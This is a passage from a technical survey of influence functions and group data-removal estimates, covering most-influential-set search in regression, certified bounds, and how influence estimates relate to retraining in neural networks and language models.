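| House prices and pool area | 3 of 340 | no | no | yes | yes |

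In the first case, 1,000 points follow a slope of about −1, and one point at (1,000,000, 1,000,000) pulls the fitted slope to nearly +1. The outlier has a leverage of almost 1, so the line passes almost exactly through it and its residual is close to zero. Huang and colleagues prove that the influence score of such a point tends to zero as the point moves outwards, while the scores of ordinary points need not. The exact single-point effect corrects for leverage, which is enough when only one point matters.

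Single-point scores aren't enough for a cluster. In the second case, 1,000 points with a downward trend lie around x = 0 and ten more lie around x = 25. These ten points are 1% of the data but supply about 96% of the spread in x that determines the slope. Removing any one leaves nine in place, so no single-point score shows the effect of removing all ten. The third case is similar because its main group has almost no spread in x.

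In the house-price data, which Huang and colleagues thinned to 340 homes, removing three changes the slope from 208 to −7. They point out that a scatter plot would have revealed such problems.

With 75,000 points and 50 features, sorting by influence took 0.03 seconds, while greedy refitting with exact effects took 76 seconds. The greedy search is fast enough for least squares, but hundreds of successive refits would take too long for a model that needs hours to train.

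### Exact search for one coefficient

A greedy search cannot undo an early choice, so it can miss the best group. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, avoid this for a regression with one coefficient. Write w = xr and c = x² for each point. Removing a group then lowers the coefficient by exactly

(sum of w over the group) / (sum of c over the kept points).

If some group of size k lowers the coefficient by more than a trial value η, rearranging that inequality shows that the group with the largest sum of w + ηc does too. Sorting by w + ηc finds this group. The algorithm then replaces η with the reduction that the group achieves, and repeats until the group stops changing. Konrad and Kuschnig prove that the final group lowers the coefficient the most of any group of its size.

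On the twelve points above, the first round uses η = 0 and selects A and a point at (1, 3). Removing them lowers the slope by 0.078. The second round uses η = 0.078, which raises B's score from −10.1 to 21.1, while the points at (1, 3) score 2.1. This round therefore selects A and B, and the third round selects the same pair.

The search took less than 0.2 seconds for groups of 100,000 in a dataset of a million points, but it is exact only for one coefficient. If the regression has other variables, the analyst first subtracts their fitted contribution and keeps that adjustment fixed during the search. A complete refit would re-estimate the adjustment, which could matter for large groups.

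Huang and colleagues found no realistic dataset on which the greedy search with exact effects failed. Konrad and Kuschnig found one that comes close, a microcredit trial in Mongolia. Beyond a certain group size in that trial, the group that lowers the estimated effect most no longer contains the best smaller group, and the greedy search falls further behind as the group grows. However, Huang and colleagues ask whether the search finds any small group that flips the sign, whereas Konrad and Kuschnig look for the largest possible effect. On most of Konrad and Kuschnig's datasets, the greedy search came close to the largest effect, even when it selected different points from the best group.

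### Certifying that no small group exists

Exact search quickly becomes impractical as the number of coefficients, d, grows. *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions* (Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) allows fractions of points to be removed and gives an exact algorithm whose running time is n raised to a power of order d³. It also proves, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that the exponent must grow at least in proportion to d. *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (2023) describes much faster algorithms for special designs, such as a single yes-or-no treatment.

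Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024), in *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, instead compute a lower bound, valid for any dataset, on the number of removals needed to flip the sign. The size of any group whose removal is found to flip the sign is an upper bound, so the true minimum lies between the two.

| Regression | Points | Coefficients | Found by sorting | Found by greedy search | Certified minimum |
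|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night lights and reported economic growth | 3,895 | 209 | 136 | 110 | 29 |
| Cash transfers, non-poor households, first period | 4,543 | 18 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Cash transfers, poor households, last period | 10,368 | 18 | 570 | 555 | 178 |
| Oregon Medicaid, days without impairment | 21,881 | 18 | 72 | 72 | 21 |

In the second row the two numbers are equal, so the smallest group has exactly five points. In the other rows, the certified minimum is between a quarter and a third of the size of the group the greedy search found, and nobody knows whether a smaller group exists. The running time grows as n²d, and the program stores three n × n matrices, which limits it to about 30,000 points on a machine with 64 gigabytes of memory.

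### When is the largest effect unusually large?

Every dataset has a most influential set, so we need a benchmark to judge whether its effect is unusually large. In *Testing Most Influential Sets*, Konrad and Kuschnig (2025) ask how large the maximum effect would be from ordinary sampling variation alone. They start from an exact formula for the effect of removing a group in least squares, with or without a ridge penalty. This formula is again the Newton estimate (H − C)⁻¹g.

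Konrad and Kuschnig derive the distribution of the maximum effect over many groups, which isn't even approximately normal. For groups of fixed size, it is Fréchet if the features or residuals have heavy tails, so very large effects remain fairly likely. With light tails, or with groups that grow more slowly than the sample, it is Gumbel, and the probability of extreme effects falls exponentially.

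To test a particular group, they set it aside, divide the other points into blocks and search each block for its most influential set. They fit the appropriate distribution to the maximum effects from the blocks and use it to calculate the probability of an effect at least as large as the tested group's.

| Coefficient | Points removed | Before | After | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrows: head and leg measurements | 1 of 1,295 | 0.011 | 0.219 | below 0.001 |
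| Boston: crime and house values | 6 of 506 | −0.108 | −0.035 | 0.001 |
| Law school: "other" race indicator | 17 of 20,800 | −0.041 | −0.022 | 0.019 |
| Law school: "other" race indicator | 77 of 20,800 | −0.041 | +0.112 | not significant |
| Adult income: male indicator | 325 of 32,561 | 0.062 | 0.021 | not significant |

The two law-school rows show why a sign flip is a poor criterion. Removing 77 points reverses the coefficient's sign, but sampling variation could explain an effect of that size. Removing 17 points only halves the coefficient, but that is a larger change than one would expect from so few points. The sparrow result probably comes from a data-entry error, since swapping that bird's two measurements would make both ordinary.

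The theory requires k/n to approach zero, so it doesn't cover removing a constant fraction of the data. It also assumes that features and residuals are independent, and the greedy search used to compute the block maxima may not find the true maximum. The p-values for larger groups are therefore less reliable than those for one or six points.

### Does a worst case say anything about ordinary data?

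One objection to studying the worst case is that nobody loses the worst 1% of a sample by chance. With 10,000 points and normally distributed scores, removing the worst 1% has about 27 times the effect of removing a typical random 1%. If data go missing at random, the standard error already describes the uncertainty and the worst case is irrelevant.

Broderick and colleagues reply that data rarely go missing at random. Survey teams fail to reach particular kinds of people, and a policy based on a study applies to a population that differs from the sample. If removing 15 of 16,500 households can reverse a result, the result might not hold in even a slightly different population. They recommend treating such results as less likely to hold elsewhere, not discarding them. This reply justifies concern about small groups, but it doesn't show that any real difference between populations resembles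 removing the worst-case group.

The objection is stronger for large fractions. Removing the worst 10% of 10,000 points can reverse an estimate 17 standard errors from zero, so almost any finding fails that test. *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023) applies the method to gene-expression data and treats groups large enough to make the approximation inaccurate as too large to matter for robustness.

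Passing the test at a large fraction is much more informative. Moitra and Rohatgi interpret stability under such removals as resilience to differences between subpopulations, and they certified that some regressions on Boston house prices keep their sign even with half of the data removed. An influence estimate cannot guarantee this, because it is least reliable for the groups that must be ruled out.

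## Neural networks: what the group estimate approximates

For a neural network, the influence estimate may approximate retraining poorly even when the group is a single point. The derivation assumed that training ends at a minimum, that the Hessian there is invertible, and that refitting leads to one particular new model. Networks usually violate all three assumptions.

### Which assumptions fail

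Suppose a very small network is fitted to the earlier example of 100 ratings with mean 11. Its prediction is the product ab of two parameters, and the loss is still squared error. Every pair with ab = 11 fits equally well, so the loss is flat along a curve of solutions. At these solutions, one eigenvalue of the Hessian is zero and H⁻¹ does not exist. Training from different starting values ends at different points on the curve, such as (1, 11) or (2, 5.5). These solutions all give the same prediction, but in larger networks different solutions usually give different predictions.

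Stopping training early can also leave the Hessian with a negative eigenvalue. At ab = 11.5 with a = b, for example, the eigenvalues are 2,350 and −50. Along a direction of negative curvature, the formula H⁻¹g gives a step toward a maximum of the local quadratic approximation instead of a minimum. The training gradient is also not zero when training stops early, so training longer would move the parameters even without removing any data.

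As the group's weight falls, the path the parameters follow may be neither unique nor smooth, because several minima can exist at each weight. The minimum that training found can also disappear, which forces the parameters to jump.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) starts from the same difficulty: with a singular Hessian, there is no unique refit to approximate. Like much other work on networks, it replaces the Hessian with the damped Gauss–Newton matrix,

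(sum over all points of JᵢᵀBᵢJᵢ) + γI.

Jᵢ contains the derivatives of the network's outputs on point i with respect to the parameters, and Bᵢ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs. The matrix leaves out the network's own curvature. For the usual losses it has no negative eigenvalues, and the damping γ makes it invertible. In the example where training stopped early, its eigenvalues are 2,300 + γ and γ.

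### The proximal Bregman response

Changing the matrix changes the question that the estimate answers. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, worked out the new question and named its answer the proximal Bregman response function. For a group with summed loss G(θ), the response is the θ that minimises

(sum over all points of Dᵢ(θ)) + (γ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖² − G(θ),

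where θˢ is the trained model, whether or not it is at a minimum. Dᵢ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the output on point i has moved from its value at θˢ. It equals the loss at the new output minus a straight-line extrapolation of the loss from the old output. For squared loss, this is half the squared difference between the new and old predictions. For cross-entropy, minimising it is equivalent to training on the model's own old predictions instead of the labels.

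Before any removal, θˢ minimises this objective because the divergences and the distance penalty are all zero there. Their combined Hessian at θˢ is exactly the damped Gauss–Newton matrix. The derivation of the influence estimate therefore does not require a converged fit, as Choi and colleagues show for groups, and the damped estimate is the first-order approximation to the proximal response.

This doesn't remove the error caused by the group's own curvature. For a removed point, Dᵢ minus the loss is linear in the network's output, so only the kept points and the distance penalty limit the change. But the first-order estimate still includes the removed points' curvature.

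The annotator's 25 ratings, which average 14, show how the three quantities relate. This version goes back to a single parameter:

| Original training | Influence estimate | Proximal response | Refit to convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converged at 11, γ = 0 | −0.750 | −1.000 | −1.0 |
| Converged at 11, γ = 100 | −0.375 | −0.429 | −1.0 |
| Stopped at 11.5, γ = 0 | −0.625 | −0.833 | −1.5 |

Damping halves the estimate's relative error against the proximal response, from 25% to 12.5%, but it moves both the estimate and the proximal response further from the refit. An estimate can therefore agree better with the proximal response while agreeing less with retraining. In the last row, −0.5 of the refit's change comes from finishing the training, not from the annotator.

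Bae and colleagues split the gap between the influence estimate and retraining into five parts. Three arise because retraining differs from the procedure that the estimate approximates. Retraining starts from scratch instead of from θˢ, has no distance penalty, and continues to reduce the training loss. The other two are approximation errors, from linearizing and from solving the linear system inexactly. In tests that deleted 20 random points one at a time, the first three parts outweighed the two errors for every kind of network tested, from small image classifiers to a two-layer language model.

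On a tenth of MNIST, the influence estimates of the change in test loss had these Pearson correlations:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from θˢ | Proximal response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Twenty deletions are too few to measure a weak correlation well, so the signs in the first two columns are unreliable. The agreement with the proximal response is also weaker than the last column suggests, with a rank correlation of only 0.52 for LeNet.

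These results are for single deletions. When Bae and colleagues removed more of the training data for a small MNIST network, the linearisation error rose sharply, and so did the gap between retraining from scratch and retraining from θˢ. For large groups, the influence estimate approximates even the proximal response less well.

Bae and colleagues argue that the proximal response is good enough for finding mislabelled or influential examples, which doesn't require exact retraining. That seems right, but the argument doesn't apply to questions about a model that was never trained on the data. Suppose a network fits every example in a group almost perfectly. The gradients on those examples are close to zero, so the proximal response to removing them is small, however badly a network trained without them would do on them.

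### Adding the curvature of the target

Heo and colleagues keep the linear parameter change v = H⁻¹g and expand the target to second order:

∇fᵀv + ½vᵀ∇²f v.

The extra term is the target-curvature correction from the earlier Taylor series. The estimate still omits the group's own curvature and the third derivative of the loss. Because v is a sum over members, the extra term is half the sum of vᵢᵀ∇²f vⱼ over all pairs of members. In logistic regression, each pair contributes the product of their prediction errors times a measure of how similar their features are. Pairs of similar points therefore contribute a positive amount if their labels match and a negative amount if their labels differ.

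Heo and colleagues tested the estimate on coherent groups. Each group consisted of a random training point and the points on which the model's predictions were most similar. Groups had 400 points, or 100 for the small Concrete dataset. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, 400 points is less than 1% of the training data. For each of 50 groups per setting, they retrained from scratch without the group and measured the change in average test loss.

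The six settings were logistic regression and a small network on MNIST, small networks on FashionMNIST, Concrete and Parkinsons, and ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10. The new estimate had the highest rank correlation with retraining in all six, up to 0.67 above that of the summed influence. The gain may be large partly because the gradient of an average test loss is usually small. The quadratic term still measures how far the removal moves the parameters in directions that matter for the test loss.

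Adding Basu and colleagues' second-order term to the new estimate either barely changed the correlation or lowered it substantially. Heo and colleagues attribute this to the weight path, which need not be smooth in a network, whereas the test loss is smooth in the parameters. They also say, incorrectly, that the older formula has no comparable pairwise structure; its own-curvature term, H⁻¹Cv, is also a sum over pairs of members.

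### Does the extra term measure redundancy?

Heo and colleagues interpret the extra term as a correction for redundancy. They say that when removing a group of near-duplicates lowers the test loss, the term shrinks the predicted benefit and so captures "the diminishing returns of removing redundant examples". The sign of the term doesn't support this in general. If the test loss curves upward, the term is positive for every removal. But removing near-duplicates together moves the parameters further than the sum of the single-point estimates predicts, which can make the benefit larger.

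The annotator's ratings can show both cases. The target is the squared loss ½(θ − y)² on one test rating y, and removing the annotator changes θ from 11 to 10:

| Test rating y | Actual change in test loss | Summed influence | With the extra term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | +3.50 | +2.25 | +2.53 |
| 10 | −0.50 | −0.75 | −0.47 |
| 5 | −5.50 | −4.50 | −4.22 |

For y = 10, the sum overstates the benefit because the test loss flattens out near its minimum, and the extra term corrects this. For y = 5, the sum already understates the benefit, and the extra term increases the error. The group is equally redundant in every row, and only the target's position differs.

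The redundancy interpretation fits adding data better, since a second copy of a point contributes less than the first. Adding a group changes the sign of the linear term but not the quadratic one, so the quadratic term also reduces the predicted benefit of helpful points.

The paper's largest experiment used this setting to select fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B, a language model. For each of seven tasks, Heo and colleagues selected 13,534 examples, or 5%, from a pool of about 270,000 instruction examples. They picked examples one at a time, and the extra term penalised candidates whose effects overlapped with those already chosen. The resulting models had the best scores on five of the seven tasks. They averaged 66.9, compared with 63.0 for models trained on a random 5% and 57.3 for models trained on the examples with the highest individual influence.

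On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, selecting examples by individual influence scored 19.4%, random selection 46.8% and the new rule 52.7%, but a method based on similarity of text representations scored 58.4%. These results are good evidence that examples with high individual scores make a poor training set when chosen together. The experiment didn't test whether the estimate predicts the size of an effect, and it didn't remove anything from a trained model's data.

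### Cancellation and the group's curvature

Choi and colleagues address the other omission, the group's own curvature, and measure accuracy against the proximal response. Their correction, discussed earlier for Dogfish, splits a removed group into clusters by gradient and rescales each cluster's part of the predicted parameter change. The scaling coefficients minimise a quadratic objective that uses the curvature of the kept points.

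With one cluster, this multiplies the influence estimate by 1/(1 − s), where s is the group's share of the curvature along the predicted direction. Several clusters allow different corrections in different directions. If the direction is unrestricted, the result is the Newton estimate with the damped Gauss–Newton matrix in place of the Hessian.

The median R² across test points was:

| Model and data | Removed at random | Plain sum | One coefficient | Two clusters | Damped Newton estimate |
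|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Dogfish | 30% | 0.862 | 0.891 | 0.945 | 0.990 |
| Small network, MNIST | 10% | 0.978 | 0.993 | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| Small network, MNIST | 30% | 0.921 | 0.964 | 0.968 | not reported |
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.891 | 0.965 | 0.975 | not reported |

R² can be high even when the predicted effects are much too large or too small. If the effects average zero and every prediction is 30% too small in magnitude, R² is still 0.91.

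The ResNet-9 row is surprising because removing 1% of the data should remove about 1% of the curvature in a typical direction. Rescaling the predictions by 1% could not raise R² from 0.891 to 0.965, so the removed groups must account for much more than 1% of the curvature along the predicted direction. This is probably because the few points with large gradients also supply much of the curvature in the same directions.

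A few unusual images can account for much of the apparent effect of removing thousands. In one removed group of 6,000 MNIST images, one cluster had 5,997 members and the other had three. Their effects on the ten digit classes partly cancelled, with a cosine similarity of −0.46. Across all 100 groups, the median similarity was −0.03, so the two clusters' effects were usually unrelated rather than opposed. Leaving out the smaller cluster's contribution lowered the median R² from 0.995 to 0.636.

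Choi and colleagues also found that, for random 1% removals, a large spread in the members' scores is often a sign that the sum is inaccurate. The rank correlation between the spread and the squared error was 0.865 on Dogfish and 0.525 on ResNet-9. With 50% removed, both correlations were below 0.15, so the spread is almost useless as a warning for large groups.

All of these groups were random, and the reference model used the same damping as the estimate. The table therefore shows that accounting for removed curvature helps in networks too, but not how well the corrected estimate predicts retraining or how it performs on coherent groups.

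### Retraining noise

Retraining gives a different model for each random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the order of the data. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, split the expected squared error of any prediction into two parts:

(prediction − average retrained result)² + variance of the retrained result.

No attribution method can reduce the variance, because it comes from the seed, not the data. It also limits the correlation a test can show. If the seed and the choice of removed group contribute equal variance to a test loss, a perfect prediction of the average result has a correlation of only 0.71 with single retraining runs.

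Averaging over seeds reduces the noise, but measuring small effects takes many runs. Suppose the test loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05, and removing one point changes its average by 0.01. Reducing the standard error to half the effect takes 200 pairs of independent runs. If removing a large group changes the average loss by 0.1, two pairs are enough for the same relative precision. Noise is therefore a smaller obstacle for large groups than for single points.

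*LoRIF* (2026) used 2,550 training runs to measure the effects of 50 single-example removals from the training data of GPT2-small. Each of 50 seeds had one run on the full data and one run for each removal. Runs with the same seed shared their initial parameters and batch order, which removes some of the noise from the comparison.

The measured effect also depends on when it is measured. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) compared language-model training runs that were identical except for one 194-token passage in one batch. The passage's effect had decayed by the final step, so the lack of a difference at the end did not mean the passage never had an effect. A source whose documents appear throughout training has many more chances to leave a lasting effect.

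Ilyas and Engstrom avoid the noise by fixing the seed, so there is a definite answer to how one training run would have ended with different data. To study a typical model, one can average these answers over several seeds.

### Tests on random subsets

Most large comparisons of attribution methods use random groups. In the usual test, the linear datamodeling score, researchers train a model on each of many random subsets of the training data and record its loss on a test point. They then calculate the rank correlation between these losses and the attribution method's predictions, and average it over test points. Some tests remove only 1% of the data, while others often train on random halves.

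Removing a random half of the data is a fairly easy test for a summed estimate, despite the group's size, if the test is scored by rank correlation. When points far outnumber parameters, the sum is too small by about the same factor for every random group of that size, and a shared factor does not affect a rank correlation. With random halves of the 100 ratings, the actual shifts in the mean are exactly twice the influence estimates, yet the correlation is 1.

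The retrained models can also be used to fit a new predictor called a linear datamodel, which linearly regresses the model's output on indicators of which points were in each subset. Each coefficient measures the average effect of including a point across many random versions of the rest of the data, whereas the influence score measures the effect of slightly reducing the point's weight when all the other data is present.

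The difference is clearest for identical points. Take the earlier coefficient that depends only on copies of one point, with a penalty of 0.1, and keep each copy with probability ½:

| Removal | Actual change | Influence estimate | Linear datamodel |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 2 copies | −0.043 | −0.023 | −0.476 |
| Both copies | −0.952 | −0.045 | −0.952 |
| One of 10 copies | −0.0011 | −0.0010 | −0.0074 |
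| All 10 copies | −0.990 | −0.0098 | −0.074 |

With two copies, a quarter of the subsets contain neither, so the regression includes the large drop that occurs when both are missing and divides it equally between them. The regression predicts the effect of removing both copies exactly but greatly overstates the effect of removing one. The derivative at full data gives a reasonable estimate for removing one copy but is almost useless for predicting the effect of removing both.

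With ten copies, only one subset in 1,024 omits them all. The linear datamodel misses 93% of the effect of removing them together, although it is still closer than the influence estimate. A random half would almost never omit all 95 carriers of the rare feature. Retraining on random subsets can therefore reveal interactions in small groups that a derivative at full data misses, but to measure the effect of a large coherent group, one has to remove it deliberately.

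### Differentiating through training

Differentiating the training run itself avoids the failed assumptions more directly. Training is a sequence of updates, and a point's weight enters every update that uses the point. Ilyas and Engstrom start with the derivative of the target with respect to the final parameters and work backwards. At each step, they add the effect of the weights on that update, then carry the derivative back to the previous parameters. The total is the exact derivative of the target with respect to every training weight.

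This calculation doesn't require training to reach a minimum, and it doesn't use an inverse Hessian. It takes three to five times as much computing as training the model, and each new target needs its own pass. Training also has to respond smoothly to small changes in the weights, and many standard training procedures don't. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as a fixed starting point, but the scores then leave out the influence of the data used in those steps.

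Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, used the same exact derivative as a benchmark for cheaper methods. Both papers removed random groups, retrained with the seed fixed, and measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual test losses:

| Training run | Source | Removed | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 | Ilyas and Engstrom | 1% | 0.96 |
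| Fine-tuning Gemma-2B on instructions | Ilyas and Engstrom | 1% | 0.97 |
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 | Chen and colleagues | 1% | 0.909 |
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 | Chen and colleagues | 5% | 0.778 |
| Fine-tuning a 92-million-parameter language model | Chen and colleagues | 1% | 0.995 |
| Fine-tuning a 92-million-parameter language model | Chen and colleagues | 5% | 0.996 |

Earlier attribution methods scored only about 0.25 on Ilyas and Engstrom's ResNet-9 and did no better than chance on Gemma-2B. Much of the poor performance of influence estimates in neural networks therefore comes from approximating the derivative badly or from comparing it with training runs that used different seeds.

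Even an exact derivative gives a straight-line extrapolation. For the annotator's ratings, differentiating through a run that converges gives −0.75, the same as the influence estimate. In ResNet-9, the correlation had already fallen noticeably with 5% of the data removed. Ilyas and Engstrom also found that accuracy had declined with 20% removed, which they attribute to curvature in the relation between the weights and the outcome.

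The language model in Chen and colleagues' test behaved almost linearly at both fractions. It was fine-tuned from a fixed pretrained checkpoint on 2,048 passages of short stories, and removing 5% meant removing about 100 of them. Such brief fine-tuning probably moves the model too little for higher-order terms to matter, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of removing 5% of the pretraining data.

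The method takes a lot of computation when there are many targets, but one backward pass can also handle a weighted combination of targets. Chen and colleagues used this to estimate the scores for 500 CIFAR-10 test images from 100 backward passes, each paired with a forward pass. With 1% of the training data removed, the correlation was 0.454, half the correlation from 500 separate passes.

### Removing whole sources from language-model data

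None of these language-model experiments compares a predicted effect with the result of retraining after removing a whole source, such as a website or a collection of books. The closest case in this literature involves a crowdworker who wrote 9% of a dataset of sentence pairs, but the model was a logistic regression. The group-removal test in *LoRIF*, run on a full corpus, measures whether the ranking is useful for choosing data to remove, not whether the predicted effects add up correctly.

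*Rewriting History* (2025) comes closer to removing a coherent group from pretraining. It selected documents relevant to particular facts, either by finding related terms that appeared together or by using a search system, and then added or removed those documents during training. Removing the documents relevant to a fact consistently made the model less likely to learn it, but did not always prevent the model from learning it.

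One possible reason is that the search missed other documents that state or imply the fact. This would then resemble the case of the identical points, and influence scores computed on the full corpus could be small for every document involved.

The effect of removing a whole source is probably harder to predict than the effect of removing the random groups in the tests above. A source in a rare language or on a specialist subject may resemble the examples that carry the rare feature, which make up a small share of the data but account for a large share of the curvature. The estimate could have a large error for such a source even with a correlation of 0.99 on random removals.
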